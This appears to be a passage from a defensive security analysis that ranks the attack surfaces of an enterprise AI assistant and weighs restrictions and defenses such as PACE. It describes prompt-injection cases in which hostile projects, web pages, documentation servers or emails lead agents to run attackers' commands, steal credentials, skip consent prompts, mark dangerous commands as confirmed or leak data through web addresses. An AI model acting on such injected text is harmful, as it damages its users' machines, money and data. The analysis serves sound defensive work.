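GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists several of the product flaws among 19 vulnerabilities in MITRE's category for prompt injection. Theia, a code editor, automatically loaded certain files from a project folder and let them replace its agent's system prompt, so opening a hostile project could lead to the attacker's commands running on the computer. In MoviePilot, a media manager, a web page could make the agent run an attacker's commands on the computer through its command tool. Attackers could use the custom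 instructions in Context7, an MCP server that supplies software documentation, to make coding agents steal credentials and delete files.

Benchmarks are a poor basis for the likelihood column. Li and colleagues built PACE, a system for checking tool calls, and measured how often attacks succeeded without it. The table shows the most successful group of attacks on each surface for one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

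| Where the attack enters | Benchmark | Success without a defense |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | WASP | 4.8% |
| Tool outputs | MCP Security Bench | 9.0% |
| Tool outputs | AgentDojo | 100% |
| Tool descriptions | MCPTox | 86.9% |
| Long-term memory | PASB | 97.5% |

The two results for tool outputs differ by a factor of eleven on the same model, so the choice of benchmark can affect the result more than the surface does. The company could use these figures to confirm that an attack is possible, but not to rank its surfaces.

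### Three restrictions

Suppose the company makes three changes. First, it removes the shell. Then it replaces the cloud token with one that can only read a single project's test results and expires after an hour. Finally, it requires a person to approve every payment and outgoing message on a separate website, using their normal login.

| Surface | Tier at first | After removing the shell | After also narrowing the token | After also requiring approval |
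|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages, plugins and the model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| System prompt and harness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Employee requests | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gateway | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mailbox, web pages, document index, code repository, memory, peer agents | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| MCP registration, descriptions and outputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cloud token | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Shell | 1 | Gone | Gone | Gone |
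| Document search, logs and monitoring | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Removing the shell doesn't lower the tier of any other surface. A hostile email can no longer run a command on the employee's computer, but it can still get the assistant to create an administrator account in the cloud. If the company instead narrowed the cloud token and kept the shell, only the token would fall to a lower tier, because the email could still take over the computer. Making both changes moves 11 other surfaces out of tier 1. A company that tested each change separately might conclude that neither was worth making.

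With both changes, the worst thing injected text can cause is a payment. Approval then lowers 10 of the 11 surfaces to tier 3. They stay there because the assistant can still open web pages, so an attacker can make it put stolen data into a web address, much as in EchoLeak. A hostile MCP server doesn't need this route, because the assistant sends it data in the arguments of ordinary tool calls.

Employee requests stay in tier 2 because someone who has stolen an employee's login can request a payment and then approve it with the same login. The company would need to require a second person's approval to rank this surface lower.

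The effect of approval also depends on the order of the tiers. If the company ranked bulk data theft above payments, each of the ten surfaces would have the same worst case before and after the third change, so approval wouldn't move any of them.

Approval can fail too, so the company should record tier 2 as the worst case if people approve payments carelessly. An approver may see the right supplier's name and not notice the wrong account number. Software can also skip the approval step. According to GCVE, a crafted prompt to Amazon's Strands Agents Tools could pass a setting that turned off the consent request, allowing the attacker's Python code to run on the machine. MoviePilot's command tool had a similar weakness, because the model could mark a dangerous command as confirmed.

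The bank should therefore check the approval itself. Amit (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *From Recon to Free Flights*, using the example of an AI travel agent that books a flight after an attacker tricks it into treating the flight as paid for. The agent is invented and the example comes from a security vendor, but the advice is sound. The booking system should look up the payment in its own database.

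### Why hostile packages stay at the top

The three restrictions limit only what the model can request. Hostile code in a package or the harness runs under the employee's account, so it can start a shell even after the company has removed the shell tool.

The restrictions still help. A malicious package would get a cloud token that is nearly useless, and the bank would still ask for approval before sending money. But the attacker would control 200 computers and any passwords stored on them, which is a tier 1 outcome.

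Lowering this surface's tier takes a different kind of change, such as running the assistant in a sandbox that contains none of the employee's files or passwords. If the sandbox held, a hostile package could copy only what passes through the assistant, and the surface would fall to tier 3. This entry also includes the model, which has a different worst case. A tampered model can only request tools, so its tier would fall along with those of the content surfaces once the first two restrictions are in place. The company should then list the model separately.

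### Prompt injection as a way in or as a category

Ten of the 17 surfaces can carry prompt injection. Employee requests can carry direct injection, and the mailbox, web pages, document index, code repository, memory, peer agents and three MCP surfaces can carry indirect injection. If the company treats injection as a way into the agent, injection's rank depends on the surface that carries it, but if the company treats injection as one category, that category takes the rank of its worst surface.

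| How the company counts injection | Position at first | Position after all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| As one category | Shared 1st | 3rd |
| As one category, indirect injection only | Shared 1st | Shared 4th |
| In a tool description | Shared 1st | Shared 4th |
| In an email | Shared 7th | Shared 8th |
| In long-term memory | Shared 13th | 15th |
| In an employee's request | Shared 13th | 3rd |

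For the permissive assistant, treating injection as one category moves an email attack from seventh place to first, although the damage it can do is the same. For the restricted assistant, the category ranks third only because someone with a stolen login can type instructions directly. A company that applied this rank to its mailbox would overestimate what a stranger's email can do.

Employee requests rise from thirteenth place to third even though they have become less dangerous, because the danger from most other surfaces has fallen further. Positions show only relative severity, so the company should always report the tier as well.

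The single category is convenient for explaining the danger to managers or deciding whether to buy a more resistant model. The separate entries are better for choosing permissions, because each has its own writers and limits.

### Limiting authority by the source of the text

The restrictions so far apply to every task, whereas PACE ties the assistant's permissions to each request. These permissions can limit the recipient, the budget and the time. A separate check traces data and blocks a call if untrusted text or protected information could influence a dangerous action.

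Li and colleagues report that PACE cut the highest attack success rate against gpt-5.6-luna on AgentDojo from 100% to 8.11%. The model completed 72.1% of its tasks with PACE and 73.8% without it. The largest loss on any full benchmark was 2.92 percentage points.

The cost was much higher in a smaller experiment that tested the two checks separately on the model Qwen-3.8-27B. AgentDyn consists of shopping, software and everyday tasks.

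| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Data tracing only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Permissions only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Complete PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

Blocking calls based on where their data came from stopped every attack in these two tests, but also nearly all the work. An assistant that reads an invoice and then pays it has to use outside text in the payment, so a rule based only on the source would block legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones. Checking the user's permissions gave nearly the same protection and let the model complete far more tasks.

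Even so, the complete system halved the number of tasks completed in this part of AgentDyn, while the same model lost only 2.85 points on the full benchmark. The experiment used a different mix of tasks. The company would have to try PACE on its own employees' work to predict how many fewer tasks the agent would complete.

PACE also did well against adaptive attacks. Li and colleagues tested 30 attacks whose goals lay outside the user's request, and let an attacking program rewrite its text in up to 50 attempts. The program reached 21 of the goals without PACE and none with it. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%.

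These results lower the likelihood of an attack, but a severity tier changes only if an outcome becomes impossible. The stricter version of PACE can rule out some outcomes if the company has correctly described every effect of every tool. Even then, an attacker can use a hostile email to misuse the authority an employee gives the agent by asking it to pay an invoice. The mailbox therefore stays in tier 2 if employees ever make such requests without separate approval, though the budget and recipient limits greatly reduce the possible loss.

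The guarantee doesn't cover calls that a tool makes internally, so a hostile package keeps its place in the ranking. *AgentCap* (2026), which describes a newer system that also gives each request its own permissions, reports fewer successful attacks in every setting tested, and none against GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo and InjecAgent. But the system doesn't yet track data sources through long-term memory or secure delegation to MCP servers that other organizations run, and the example assistant has long-term memory and uses such servers.

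Memory is difficult because a note the assistant saves may not show where its content came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the platform keep the record of each note's origin, so the model never has to decide how much to trust the note.

*AGATE* (2026), which describes another system that tracks data sources, reports a different limit. An ordinary job, such as converting a file and sending it on, can produce the same pattern of data as a theft. The system's recipient check can also accept a message with several addresses even if only one matches the permission. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends using fixed access limits and source tracking together. For the example company, the fixed limits should come first because they lower the tiers even when source tracking fails.

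### When nearly everything is in the top tier

The first ranking puts 15 of the 17 surfaces in tier 1, so it is little help in deciding which one the company should protect first. But it shows that the shell and the cloud token account for most of the severity. Restricting those two changed the tier of a dozen surfaces at once, which a mailbox filter could not have done.

Decimal scores would separate the surfaces, but often for the wrong reasons. The security company VulnCheck scored the Context7 flaw at 6.4 (Medium) with CVSS 4.0 and at 9.0 (Critical) with CVSS 3.1, according to GCVE. Version 4.0 gives less weight to damage outside the flawed program, and here all the damage was outside it, on the victim's computer. The outcome was the same under both versions, so the flaw's tier would be too. OWASP advises AIVSS users to rely on the band instead of the decimal.

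The company can also use a decision tree, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), to decide what to repair first. It answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead directly to an action. CISA and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created SSVC in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Releases Decision Tree Model to Help Companies Prioritize Vulnerability Patching*.

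The decision tree in CISA's guide (2022) has five inputs: whether attackers use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, how important the system is to the organization's work, and how much the public could suffer. It leads to one of four decisions: Track, Track* (watch more closely), Attend or Act. For most of the injection flaws on GCVE's page, CISA recorded no known exploitation, no automation and total control. With those inputs, the tree gives only Track, or Track* if the system is essential or the public could suffer irreversible harm.

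A simpler decision tree came with CISA's (2026) June 10 directive to federal agencies. It sets deadlines based on the answers to four yes-or-no questions, which CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lays out in full. The tree is for individual flaws, but the company can also use it for weaknesses in its tier 1 surfaces.

| Weakness | On CISA's list of exploited flaws | Open to the public | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
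|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox, if the same email works on many companies | No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Shared mailbox, if each attack needs tailoring | No | Yes | No | Total | 14 days |
| Document index, which only employees can edit | No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |
| A flawed package that attackers already exploit automatically | Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

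The tree considers likelihood, which the severity ranking leaves out, so it can separate surfaces that tie in that ranking. A weakness in the document index can wait for the next upgrade even though it could let an attacker take control of a computer. The company therefore shouldn't use the tree's deadlines to decide what the assistant is allowed to do.

The technical question in both trees also measures control of the flawed component, not the harm that follows. An attacker can have "total" control of an assistant without tools and still be able to do very little. *AIVSS*, CERT/CC's unfinished tree for agents, addresses this by including the agent's freedom to act and the damage to the wider organization. If nobody has exploited the flaw and the agent has little or moderate freedom, the repair can follow the normal schedule when the damage would stop at one major business function, but must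 happen outside it when the whole organization is at risk. For these agents, reducing the possible damage changes when the repair is due, but adding oversight alone doesn't.

Both the tiers and the deadlines go out of date. CISA recommends dating every answer about exploitation, because attackers may begin using a flaw the next day. The severity tiers need rechecking whenever a tool or permission changes, but this is quick, since a new action changes a surface's tier only if it is worse than the current worst case. Adding a tool that permanently deletes documents would leave every tier unchanged in the permissive assistant, but in the restricted one it would move ten surfaces from tier 3 to tier 2 if the tool had no approval step.
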